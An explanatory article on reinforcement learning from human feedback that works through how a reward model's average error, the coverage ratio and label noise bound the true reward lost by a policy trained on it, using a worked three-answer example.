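# Average error of a reward model and the quality of the policy trained on it

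## Reward models, policies and regret

A reward model is a function that gives a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, a numerical score that estimates how good it is. Developers fit the function to human judgements and then train an AI system to produce behaviour that scores highly on it. The training methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The true reward, R, scores behaviour as the designers intend. Developers usually cannot observe R directly and must infer it from labels, such as a rater's choice between two answers. The learned reward, R̂, is the reward model itself, which approximates R and is used in its place during training.

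An obvious way to grade R̂ is by its normalised error, ε, which is the average absolute difference between R̂ and R on cases drawn from some data distribution D, divided by the range of R (its largest value minus its smallest). A developer mostly wants to know how well the system will behave after training on R̂, which ε does not directly measure.

### From human judgements to a learned reward

In textbook reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. For many real tasks no such signal exists, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, note how hard it is to write a reward function by hand that never encourages unwanted behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) put a human overseer in the place of the missing signal. The overseer looks at two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. *Fine-Tuning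 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the same idea to text, where qualities such as helpfulness or style resist definition but a reader can still tell the better of two answers. The procedure now goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its core has two steps:

1. Fit R̂ to human judgements about cases from D.
2. Optimise a policy on R̂. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are answers.

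A round of supervised training on good sample answers usually comes first. It produces the reference policy, from which the second step starts.

Some systems do not use a separate learned reward. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often mark an answer right or wrong. Such checks do not capture tone, safety or general helpfulness (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the human comparisons without a separate R̂.

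What a comparison looks like is clear from an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the second answer, and the dataset records that choice. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired contests. It makes the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

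P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))))

where x is the prompt. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting R̂ means searching for the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice R̂ is itself a large language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point of R̂. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared one R. Real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and ignoring this can bias the fit.

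### Return, visited distribution and regret

The standard setting for the second step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a probability rule for which situation follows when the policy takes a given action, a distribution over starting situations, a reward for each pair of situation and action, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward at step t carries weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. The expected return of a policy π is the average discounted total that it collects,

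J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and action at step t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, J lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

The same quantity has a second form, which matters more for judging a reward model. Count how often π reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later visits discounted in the same way:

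d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes these weights add up to one, so d_π is a probability distribution, the visited distribution of π. Regrouping the sum for J by situation and action, where before it ran over time, gives

J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d_π(s, a) R(s, a).

Expected return is thus the average reward over the situations and actions the policy visits, times a constant. Replacing R with R̂ in the formula gives the return that the policy appears to earn during training. An error in R̂ for a given situation and action distorts this apparent return in proportion to how often the policy takes that action in that situation, so errors where the policy never goes have no effect.

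For language models, the setting usually has one step, in which the policy receives a prompt, gives an answer and gets a reward for it. Each prompt is independent of the previous one. J(π) is then the average reward of the policy's answers, with no discounting, and the probability of a prompt x and answer y in the visited distribution is the frequency of x times π(y | x).

A single prompt with three possible answers is enough to work with. Call the answers A, B and C.

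| Answer | Share of the data (D) | True reward (R) | Learned reward (R̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1.2 |

Answer A is good, and answers B and C are worthless. The reward model R̂ is exactly right about A and B but badly wrong about C, which makes up one case in a hundred.

The regret of a policy is the true reward lost by using it in place of the best one: max J − J(π), where the maximum runs over all policies. Its size depends on the units of R. Multiply every reward by 100 and every regret grows a hundredfold, though no policy has become any worse. Skalse and colleagues therefore scale a loss of return by the gap between the best and the worst policy. Measured from the best policy, this gives the normalised regret,

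(max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

which runs from 0 for a best policy to 1 for a worst one. (If all policies earn the same return the fraction has no value, but then the choice of policy makes no difference either.) In the example the best policy always answers A and has J = 1, while any policy that never answers A has J = 0. A policy that gives the three answers as often as they occur in D has J = 0.495 and a normalised regret of 0.505. All these figures use R. The learned reward decides which policy comes out of training and has no part in scoring the result.

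### Optimising the policy, and how far it moves from the data

Developers seldom push R̂ as high as it will go. They subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, π_ref, and choose the policy that maximises

E[R̂(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's own answers of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The best policy for this objective has a closed form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(β R̂(x, y)). One extra point of learned reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(β). β is the optimisation pressure. When it is near zero, the policy stays close to the reference, and when it is large, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest R̂. (Many researchers, including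 Chen and colleagues, write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β here.) The penalty helps the model keep skills from its earlier training. It is also meant to limit the effect of errors in R̂. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* uses it to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward.

That justification takes for granted that the reference policy and the data lie close together. They need not. The comparisons behind R̂ may come from quite different models; PRISM alone contains answers from 21 of them. What limits the trustworthiness of R̂ is distance from D, and a direct measure of that is the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which a policy visits any situation and action more often than D does:

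C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / D(s, a).

Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call this the concentrability coefficient. It is never below 1, because both distributions sum to one and so neither can be below the other everywhere. It is infinite if the policy does anything that has zero probability under D. A large value means that the data do not cover what the policy visits. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) says this makes it difficult to learn about the policy from the data.

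In the one-step case, if each prompt is as frequent in the data as in training, the prompt frequencies cancel and the coverage ratio is the largest value of π(y | x) / D(y | x). In the example with three answers, a policy that copies the frequencies in D has a coverage ratio of 1. A policy that always answers A has a ratio of 1/0.495, or about 2, and one that always answers C has a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100.

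*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this ratio to distinguish datasets that cover a particular policy, typically the best one, from datasets that cover every policy. Covering every policy often requires allowing a much larger ratio. Here the ratio is about 2 for the best policy and 100 for all policies at once. Covering only the best policy may not be enough for a reward model, because nobody knows before training which policy will result from optimizing R̂.

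### Test error and optimisation

In ordinary supervised learning, average error on held-out data is a good guide to error in use. Suppose a hospital trains a program to find fractures in X-ray images and tests it on held-out images. If next month's images come from the same source, the average error on the test set estimates the average error in use, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise. The program will still misread some images, but such images will be as rare in use as they were in the test. The program's output for one image does not affect which image comes next.

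Optimisation removes that last condition, because in the second step R̂ scores answers that the current policy produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmark scores may be misleading when those answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. They will tend to differ, since training is meant to change what the policy does. Liu and colleagues add that the trained policy may favour outputs that were rare in or absent from the preference data.

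Training makes answers with high R̂ more frequent. An answer can have high R̂ because its true reward is high or because R̂ overestimates it, and training favours both kinds of answer. The policy therefore shifts preferentially towards answers that R̂ overestimates, whereas errors might cancel if the shift were random.

Chen and colleagues give a small example in which more data does not solve this problem. There are two options, with true average rewards 1 and 0. A learner has N measurements, N − 1 of the good option and one of the bad option, each with noise of standard deviation 1. It picks the option with the higher measured average. Its expected loss is at least 0.075 however large N is, because the single measurement of the bad option comes out above 1 about 16% of the time, and more measurements of the good option cannot correct it. Yet the bad option makes up only 1/N of the data,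 so its contribution to the average error shrinks towards zero as N grows.

The error at C in the table could arise in a similar way. If developers draw pairs of answers independently from D, only about one pair in a hundred compares A with C. A rater whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward will choose C in such a pair 27% of the time. With a few hundred comparisons, the evidence that A is better than C may consist of only two or three choices.

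Developers could avoid grading R̂ directly by training a policy on it and scoring that policy with fresh human judgements. Skalse and colleagues object that this is very expensive and that a bad result doesn't show whether the learned reward or the optimisation is at fault. A number that developers could compute before training the policy would be very useful if it came with a guarantee. The normalised error is a natural candidate. In the three-answer example it is only 0.012, yet a worthless answer has the highest learned reward in the table. This raises the question of whether a reward that is nearly right on average is safe to optimise.

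## Computing the normalised error

The normalised error of a learned reward is

ε = E_D |R̂ − R| / range(R).

where E_D stands for the average over cases drawn from D. In the three-answer example only C contributes an error, so the average difference is 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. The range of R is 1, and so ε = 0.012.

The measure is older than today's reward models. Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001), in *Eigentaste*, used it to grade a system that recommended jokes, whose users rated each joke from −10 to +10. They divided the average absolute error by 20, the length of the scale. If ratings and guesses were both spread evenly over the scale, random guessing would score 0.333. Predicting each joke's average rating for every user scored 0.203, and the best methods they tried scored 0.187. The best personalised prediction was thus only 0.016 better than one that ignored personal taste, so an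 ε is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial guess would score. In the three-answer example, the best constant guess is 0 for every answer, which is wrong only about A and has an error of 0.495, so 0.012 looks excellent by comparison.

### The divisor

Dividing by the range of R removes the units, so multiplying both R and R̂ by 100 leaves ε unchanged. But the range depends only on the best and worst cases, which may both be very rare. Suppose the prompt had a fourth possible answer, so harmful that its true reward was −99, and that R̂ scored it correctly but D practically never contained it. The range of R would rise from 1 to 100 and ε would fall from 0.012 to 0.00012, though R̂ would be as wrong about C as before. Normalised regret would shrink in the same way, because always answering C would now lose 1/100 of the gap between the best and the worst policy instead of the whole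 gap. Any relation between the two numbers therefore still holds, but a reader who sees only ε will think the reward model is a hundred times better than it was.

Testers who do not know the full range can use the range of the cases they sampled. Extremes outside the sample then have no influence, but the divisor depends on the sample size, since more cases can only widen the range. Two teams that find the same average error, one on a hundred cases and the other on a million, may therefore report different values of ε. The sampled range is never larger than the full one, so using it can only raise ε, which is safer than lowering it. Where raters use a fixed scale, as with the jokes, its length is the natural divisor. Another option is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of R, which a few extreme cases do not affect, though it has no fixed relation to the gap between the best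 and the worst policy.

Dividing by the range of R causes a worse problem when there are several prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally frequent and each has two equally frequent answers. The true rewards are 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 100 and 101 on the other. R̂ swaps the two values on each prompt, so it is wrong by 1 everywhere and always gives the worse answer the higher reward. The range of R is 101, so ε = 1/101, which is less than 0.01, even though optimising R̂ produces the worst possible policy. The range is this large because it includes differences between answers to different prompts, and a policy has no effect on which prompts it receives. A better divisor for one-step tasks is the range of R within each prompt, averaged over prompts. This average equals the gap in expected true reward between the best and worst policies, and dividing by it gives an error of 1 in this example.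 When there is only one prompt, as in the three-answer example, the two divisors are equal.

The range of R̂ is a poor substitute for the proper divisor because developers control R̂, even though they can compute it wherever they like. In the three-answer example, dividing by this range gives 0.012/1.2 = 0.01. If R̂ gave C a score of 12, the error at C would be ten times as large, but the result would still be 0.12/12 = 0.01, whereas ε with the proper divisor would rise to 0.12. A developer could also assign −1,000 to a string of gibberish that never occurs in D, which would leave the average error unchanged but reduce the quotient to about 0.00001.

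### Absolute and squared error

Much of the theory uses squared differences. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, for instance, grade the reward model by the average of (R̂ − R)² on its training distribution. If no error exceeds M, the two kinds of average limit each other:

E|R̂ − R| ≤ √E(R̂ − R)² ≤ √(M · E|R̂ − R|).

The left inequality holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. The right one holds because each squared error is at most M times the absolute error. In the three-answer example, the average squared error is 0.01 × 1.2² = 0.0144. Its root is 0.12, which is ten times the average absolute error and equals the upper bound, √(1.2 × 0.012). When every error has the same size, the average absolute error equals the root of the average squared error.

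Both averages are worth computing, because the average squared error divided by the average absolute error can't exceed the largest error. Here the ratio is 0.0144/0.012 = 1.2, so R̂ must be off by at least 1.2 on some answer, and 1.2 is exactly its error at C. The average absolute error of 0.012 alone doesn't show that R̂ is off by more than the entire range of R on any answer.

### Scale and offset

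Some reward models with a large ε are harmless. If R̂ = 2R, the scores of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 0. The only error is 1 point at A, and ε = 0.495. If R̂ = R + 5, every answer is off by 5 points, so ε = 5. Both reward models give A the highest score, so maximising either one produces the best policy. The original reward model has a far smaller ε but gives C the highest score.

| Learned reward | Scores of A, B, C | ε | Highest-scoring answer |
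|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1, 0, 1.2 | 0.012 | C |
| 2R | 2, 0, 0 | 0.495 | A |
| 0 for every answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0.495 | none |
| R + 5 | 6, 5, 5 | 5 | A |

The two middle rows have the same ε, though one reward is a perfect guide and the other gives no guidance at all.

When training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, adding 5 to every score still doesn't change the trained policy. It multiplies the weight of each answer by exp(5β), and this common factor cancels when the weights are normalised into probabilities. But doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the optimisation pressure β. A developer who tunes β by watching the trained policy will largely undo this effect.

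One response is to use a distance between rewards that by construction ignores scale and other harmless changes. A simpler one is to align R̂ with R before measuring the error, by replacing R̂ with aR̂ + b, where a is positive and a and b are chosen to minimise the average absolute difference from R. If R̂ = 2R, the best choice is a = 1/2 and b = 0, and if R̂ = R + 5, it is a = 1 and b = −5. The aligned error is zero in both cases. Alignment doesn't help the reward model in the original example, whose error stays at 0.012. A and B make up 99% of D and R̂ already fits both, so any change of scale or offset adds more error there than it removes at C. The scale a must be positive because a negative value could turn a perfectly reversed reward into a perfect one.

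### Estimating ε from a sample

Testers can rarely average over all of D, so they draw n cases, obtain R for each and average the absolute errors. In the three-answer example, a sample of 100 draws has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing no C, which makes the estimated error exactly zero. There is another 37% chance that the sample contains C once, which gives the correct 0.012, and a 26% chance that it contains C at least twice, which gives 0.024 or more.

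A tester needs 299 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing C at least once. If n draws contain no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that errors make up less than about 3/n of D. After 100 draws without an error, that limit is 3%. If no error exceeds 1.2, ε could then be as high as 0.036, three times its actual value.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval that holds for every possible distribution of errors between 0 and M. The sample average lies within t of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ once

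n ≥ M² ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

If errors lie between 0 and 1.2, estimating ε to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 26,600 draws. Even then, the interval around an estimate of 0.012 would run from 0.002 to 0.022. Estimating ε to within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many draws, nearly 2.7 million.

These numbers are high because the inequality must cover the worst distribution, in which half the errors are 0 and half are 1.2. The errors in the example vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Under the usual normal approximation, about 550 draws would be enough. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as M, gives about 1,350. But the tester doesn't know the variance and must estimate it from the same sample. In the 37% of samples of size 100 that miss C, the estimated variance is zero and the normal interval is the single point zero, so it fails when the tester most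 needs a warning. Hoeffding's interval for such a sample, from 0 to 0.163, is correct but too wide to be much use.

M is also an assumption. Clipping R̂ (replacing scores beyond a limit with that limit) bounds it on one side, and a rating scale with fixed ends bounds R.

Draws must also be independent, and several answers to the same prompt are not. Tang and colleagues study averages over n prompts with K sampled answers each. Their subject is the reward of a trained policy together with its penalty, but without the penalty the argument applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, including an absolute error. With probability at least 1 − δ the sampling error is at most

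√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK).

More answers per prompt shrink only the term that contains K. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts give a limit of 0.062, while one answer to each of 10,000 prompts gives 0.030.

### When only comparisons exist

So far the tester has had a value of R for every sampled case. Comparisons don't provide these values, and Tang and colleagues observe that the squared error is typically not directly observable from them either. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons do not determine the zero point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point may differ for each prompt. The raw ε of a reward model fitted to comparisons is therefore arbitrary.

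Even differences between scores can be estimated only if comparisons link the items. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, recalls the classical condition for a fixed set of items. The comparisons must be strongly connected, which means that a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. If A has won all its comparisons, the fit keeps improving as A's score rises, so no finite score is best. Reward models share parameters across answers, so similar features can substitute for direct links. But if raters have compared poems only with poems and summaries only with summaries, the data still do not determine how a poem's score relates to a summary's. Statisticians have derived confidence intervals for score differences in the classical setting. Liu and colleagues explain that the width of these intervals depends on how connected and balanced the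 comparisons are, and that the theory is much harder for language models, which keep generating new answers.

The scale of R is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which each rater has a reliability that multiplies the reward difference. Halving every rater's reliability affects their choices in the same way as halving all the reward differences, so comparisons alone determine R only up to a positive factor.

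One way to remove the offsets is to measure errors in differences. Draw two answers y and y′ to the same prompt independently from D, and compare the gap in R̂ with the gap in R:

G = E |(R̂(y) − R̂(y′)) − (R(y) − R(y′))|.

Any constant that R̂ adds to a whole prompt cancels. Write e for the error R̂ − R and m for its median on the prompt. Subtracting m is the best possible choice of offset for absolute error, so E|e − m| is the error that remains after alignment. It satisfies

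E|e − m| ≤ G ≤ 2 E|e − m|.

The left inequality holds because, for any fixed y′, e(y′) is a constant, and no constant is closer to e on average than the median of e. The right one follows from the triangle inequality, |e(y) − e(y′)| ≤ |e(y) − m| + |e(y′) − m|. The gap error thus determines the aligned absolute error to within a factor of two. In the three-answer example, exactly one of the two answers is C in 1.98% of pairs, so G = 0.0198 × 1.2 = 0.0238, just under twice the aligned absolute error of 0.012.

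In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) centre each function by subtracting its average over the answers to a prompt. They show that the average squared error in the gaps is exactly twice the average squared error between the centred functions. In the example, these errors are 0.0285 and 0.0143. Centring on the average suits squared error only. In the example, it would raise the absolute error from 0.012 to 0.0238, because the error on C changes the average, and subtracting that average shifts A and B, which were right.

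The divisor also has to change. Because the zero point of R is arbitrary for each prompt, the range of R over all cases is meaningless, and the only range left to divide by is the average range within prompts.

The last step is to find the true gaps. If many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefers y, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap as ln(p/(1 − p)). This is expensive. With 100 raters and a true gap of 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.23, and reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.1 takes nearly 2,000 raters for that one pair. If all raters agree, the estimated gap is infinite. It is cheaper to collect numerical ratings on a small sample and use them to fix the scale and the gaps, but this requires at least two rated answers per prompt. With only one, a separate offset for each prompt absorbs the whole error, and every reward model gets a perfect aligned score.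 Ranking accuracy avoids these difficulties because it uses only the order of the answers, but it therefore doesn't measure the size of any error.

### Noisy labels

Ratings are noisy, so even a perfect R̂ has a positive error when measured against them. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) reports that many researchers' newest algorithms for predicting movie ratings had an average absolute error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, or 0.18 after dividing by the scale's length of 4. Older algorithms did about as well once tuned. The paper suggests that this level of error may be a "magic barrier" to further improvement, because people give different ratings when they rate the same movie at different times.

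Noise also distorts comparisons between reward models. Suppose each rating in the three-answer example is either R + 0.5 or R − 0.5, with equal probability. A perfect reward model then has a measured absolute error of 0.5. The reward model in the example has a measured error of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.507, which is only 0.007 higher, although its true error is 0.012. Minimising absolute error against individual ratings can also favour the wrong score. If 60% of raters give an answer 1 and 40% give it 0, their average rating is 0.6, but the score with the smallest average absolute error is 1.

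Squared error is easier to correct for noise. If the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on R̂, it only adds its own variance to the average squared error. In the example, the measured values are 0.25 for a perfect reward and 0.2644 for R̂, and the difference is the true average squared error, 0.0144. Testers can remove the noise if two raters independently score each answer. With ratings L₁ and L₂, the average of (R̂ − L₁)(R̂ − L₂) equals the average of (R̂ − R)², because the independent noise terms cancel on average. The square root of this average, divided by the range of R, is an upper limit on ε. In the example the limit is 0.12, which is ten times the true ε.

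All this assumes that raters are right on average. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who attend to only part of what matters and otherwise rely on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Suppose inattention shrinks A's lead over C, as raters see it, from 1 to 0.2, while a familiar format adds 0.5 in C's favour. The raters then choose C 57% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly ranks C above A.

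A single reward can explain a set of choices only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of answers. For example, if they are 1 for A over B and 0 for B over C, they must be −1 for C over A. A consistent default passes this check because it acts just like a reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that, without further assumptions, many combinations of reward, attention and defaults produce identical choices. When testers measure error against such labels, they get the distance from R̂ to what the raters reward in practice. They cannot find out how far what the raters reward is from R by collecting more labels of the same kind.

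### Training on values or on differences

The choice between values and differences arises in training as well as testing. Developers who have numerical ratings can fit R̂ to the ratings themselves (pointwise) or to the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt (pairwise). Earlier experiments gave mixed results on which works better. Lee and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting error for both.

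In their setting there are n prompts with K rated answers each. The average rating of an answer is the sum of a part that the learner can represent and an offset that depends only on the prompt. Raters may, for example, be generous to every answer on an easy question. The learner picks the candidate function with the smallest squared error on the ratings or on their differences, and the score is the centred squared error. Suppose there are H candidates, with no score larger in size than F and no rating larger than L, and let the noise have variance σ². Let q be the average squared distance between the average ratings and the closest candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the centred squared error is at most

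pointwise: 2q + [(22F² + 4FL)/n + 18σ²/(nK)] ln(H/δ)

pairwise: [56F²/(3n) + (32σ² + 64FL/3)/(nK)] ln(2H/δ).

The important difference is 2q, which no amount of data removes. An example with two candidate reward models shows where it comes from. Suppose answers A and C have true rewards 1 and 0, and raters add 3 points to every answer to this prompt, giving ratings of 4 and 3. One candidate correctly scores A and C as 1 and 0, and the other scores them as 3 and 4. The second candidate is off from each rating by only 1, while the correct one is off by 3, so pointwise fitting selects the second and ranks C above A. Pairwise fitting uses only the gap of +1 between the ratings, so it selects the correct candidate. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the pointwise method keeps a positive regret while the pairwise method has zero regret, with a probability that approaches one exponentially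 fast as the number of prompts grows.

The size of the ratings, L, also matters less in pairwise fitting than in pointwise fitting when each prompt has about six or more answers. The pairwise term for L has a larger constant, but it shrinks with the total number of ratings and not just with the number of prompts.

Neither limit is tight enough to exclude the error in the three-answer example. With 10,000 prompts, ten ratings per prompt, 1,000 candidates, F = 1.2, L = 1, σ² = 0.25 and 95% confidence, the pairwise limit is about 0.032. If every prompt were like the three-answer example, the centred squared error would be 0.0143, less than half the limit.

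For linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, neither method always has the better limit. Pairwise fitting still removes the offsets, but it learns little when most answers to a prompt are alike. In one example from Lee and colleagues, answers come in two kinds, and one kind has probability p. If p is 0.01, as for answer C, only 1.98% of pairs contain both kinds. The factor for unusual features is then about 50 in the pairwise limit and about 4 in the pointwise limit. This factor multiplies only a term that shrinks with the square of the number of ratings, so it matters most when there are few ratings.

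Their simulations are consistent with this. With 200 prompts and eight answers each, pointwise fitting had lower regret than pairwise fitting in every run that had no offsets and where answers to the same prompt differed in value. Informative pairs were rare when the setting that controls how often the less common kind of answer appears was 2%. In that case, pairwise fitting had the lower regret once the offsets were large enough.

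They then tried both methods on language-model answers, using 1,000 prompts and 1,000 answers to each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models supplied the ratings. They trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts and tested how good an answer the scorers selected for each of the other 200. With 64 or more rated answers per prompt, pairwise fitting had lower average regret for all three sources of ratings, and with 512 it reduced average regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few developers have 64 human ratings for each prompt, and ratings from a reward model lack the inconsistency of human ones. The proofs concern squared error on numerical ratings, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry fit that developers use when they have only comparisons.

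## Turning average error into a limit on lost reward

A low ε limits how much true reward a policy can lose after training on R̂. But the limit also depends on the coverage ratio, and it is usually too loose to be useful for a policy that moves far from the data. The derivation applies to any reward model, regardless of how it was fitted.

### Splitting the regret

Write π* for the best policy under the true reward and π̂ for the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. J(π) is the true return of a policy, and Ĵ(π) is the return computed with R̂ in place of R. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the regret of π̂ into three differences:

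J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is the amount by which R̂ underrates the best policy, and Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. The difference in the middle, Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂), can't be positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

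In the three-answer example, the best policy π* always answers A and the chosen policy π̂ always answers C. R̂ scores A correctly, so its error on π* is 0, but it overrates π̂ by 1.2. The learned return of π* minus that of π̂ is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The sum 0 + 1.2 − 0.2 equals the true regret of 1, and leaving out the −0.2 gives 1.2.

Training rarely finds the exact optimum of R̂. If it stops at a policy whose learned return is η below the maximum, the middle difference is at most η, and the limit on regret grows by η. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) include a term of this kind in their results in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*.

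In a one-step task, each of the two remaining differences is, up to sign, the average of the error e = R̂ − R over one policy's answers. Regret is therefore at most the average of |e| over the answers of π* plus the average of |e| over the answers of π̂. A tester instead measures the average of |e| over D.

### From the policy's answers to the data

Multiplying and dividing by D connects the two kinds of average:

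E_π|e| = Σ d_π |e| = Σ D · (d_π / D) · |e| ≤ C(π) · Σ D |e| = C(π) × range(R) × ε.

Statisticians call this a change of measure. The inequality replaces every ratio d_π/D with the largest one, the coverage ratio C(π). If that ratio is infinite, there is no limit at all. Applying the step to both policies gives

regret ≤ range(R) × (C* + Ĉ) × ε,

where C* is the coverage ratio of π* and Ĉ that of π̂.

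The product range(R) × ε is the average absolute error in its original units, so a wide range of R makes ε look small but doesn't lower the limit on lost reward. Developers may also align R̂ with R before they measure the error, because this doesn't change which policy is optimal for R̂. When they can only measure differences between answers, they can replace range(R) × ε with the gap error G, which is never smaller than the aligned error.

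In the three-answer example, the limit is (2.02 + 100) × 0.012 = 1.22, and the true regret is 1. Of the excess, 0.2 comes from dropping the middle difference and 0.024 from allowing for an error at A, where R̂ has none. The inequality is nearly tight, but it is useless here because true rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1, so a developer knows without measuring anything that no policy can have a regret above 1.

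### How small ε would have to be

To guarantee a regret below 0.1 with the same two coverage ratios, the developer needs an ε below 0.1/102.02, or about 0.001, which is a twelfth of its actual value.

This looks excessive for the example because the guarantee has to hold for every true reward. In the example, for R̂ to score C above A, its errors on the two answers must add up to at least 1, which requires an ε of at least 0.01. But if the true reward of C were 0.9, an error of slightly more than 0.1 on C would make always answering C optimal for R̂. Then ε would be about 0.001 and the regret would be 0.1, just under the limit of 0.102.

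Verifying such a small ε takes many labelled answers. Even if the reward model made no errors on them, a tester would need about 3,700 to be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001, assuming that no error can exceed 1.2.

The requirement soon becomes unreachable as the number of possible answers grows. If a prompt has K possible answers, at least one of them has a probability of 1/K or less under D, and a policy that always gives that answer has a coverage ratio of at least K. Unless the developer can rule that policy out, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 on a range of 1 requires an ε below roughly 0.1/K. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 2.5 billion possible two-token answers, so ε would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. If errors are at most 1, confirming an ε of 0.1/K takes about 30 × K labels without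 an error, which is thirty per possible answer and enough for the developer to look up the rewards without a reward model.

The count of all possible answers is a worst case, and two things can reduce it. First, Lee and colleagues count only answers that at least one candidate reward function would rank first. If no candidate could give gibberish the top score, it doesn't matter how rare gibberish is in the data. This helps when the set of candidates is small and well understood, but this property is hard to prove for a large neural network. Second, the penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps the ratio between the trained and reference policies bounded, as *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes.

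### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, the return carries the extra factor 1/(1 − γ), and the same derivation gives

regret ≤ range(R) × (C* + Ĉ) × ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the extra factor is 100. If the policy faced the three-answer prompt again at every step, the regret would be 100 and the limit would be 122.

The extra factor cancels in the normalised regret only if the gap between the best and worst policies is at its maximum, range(R)/(1 − γ). The gap is often much smaller. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 everywhere else, and no policy can spend more than 1% of its discounted time in that situation. The gap is then at most 0.01/(1 − γ), and the limit on normalised regret is at least 100 times (C* + Ĉ) × ε.

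Raters often judge a whole sequence of steps rather than each step. The obvious change of measure then compares the probabilities of whole sequences, and Jia and colleagues show that this ratio can be exponentially larger than the ratio for single steps. Suppose a policy goes left or right at each of 20 steps, the situation records only the step number, and D contains both directions equally often. A policy that always goes left takes each step twice as often as D does, but it produces its one sequence 2²⁰, or about a million, times as often.

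Jia and colleagues prove that the ratio for single steps is nevertheless enough. In a task of H steps, the average absolute error in a policy's total reward is at most a constant times

√(H³ × C(π) × average squared error of the totals in the data).

If R̂ gets the totals right, each part of its error must be nearly constant. This is surprising, because errors at different steps could cancel in the total and reappear when the policy changes. The proof relies on the fact that, given the current situation, what happens later doesn't depend on what happened before. The errors before and after a frequently visited situation therefore vary independently and can't reliably cancel.

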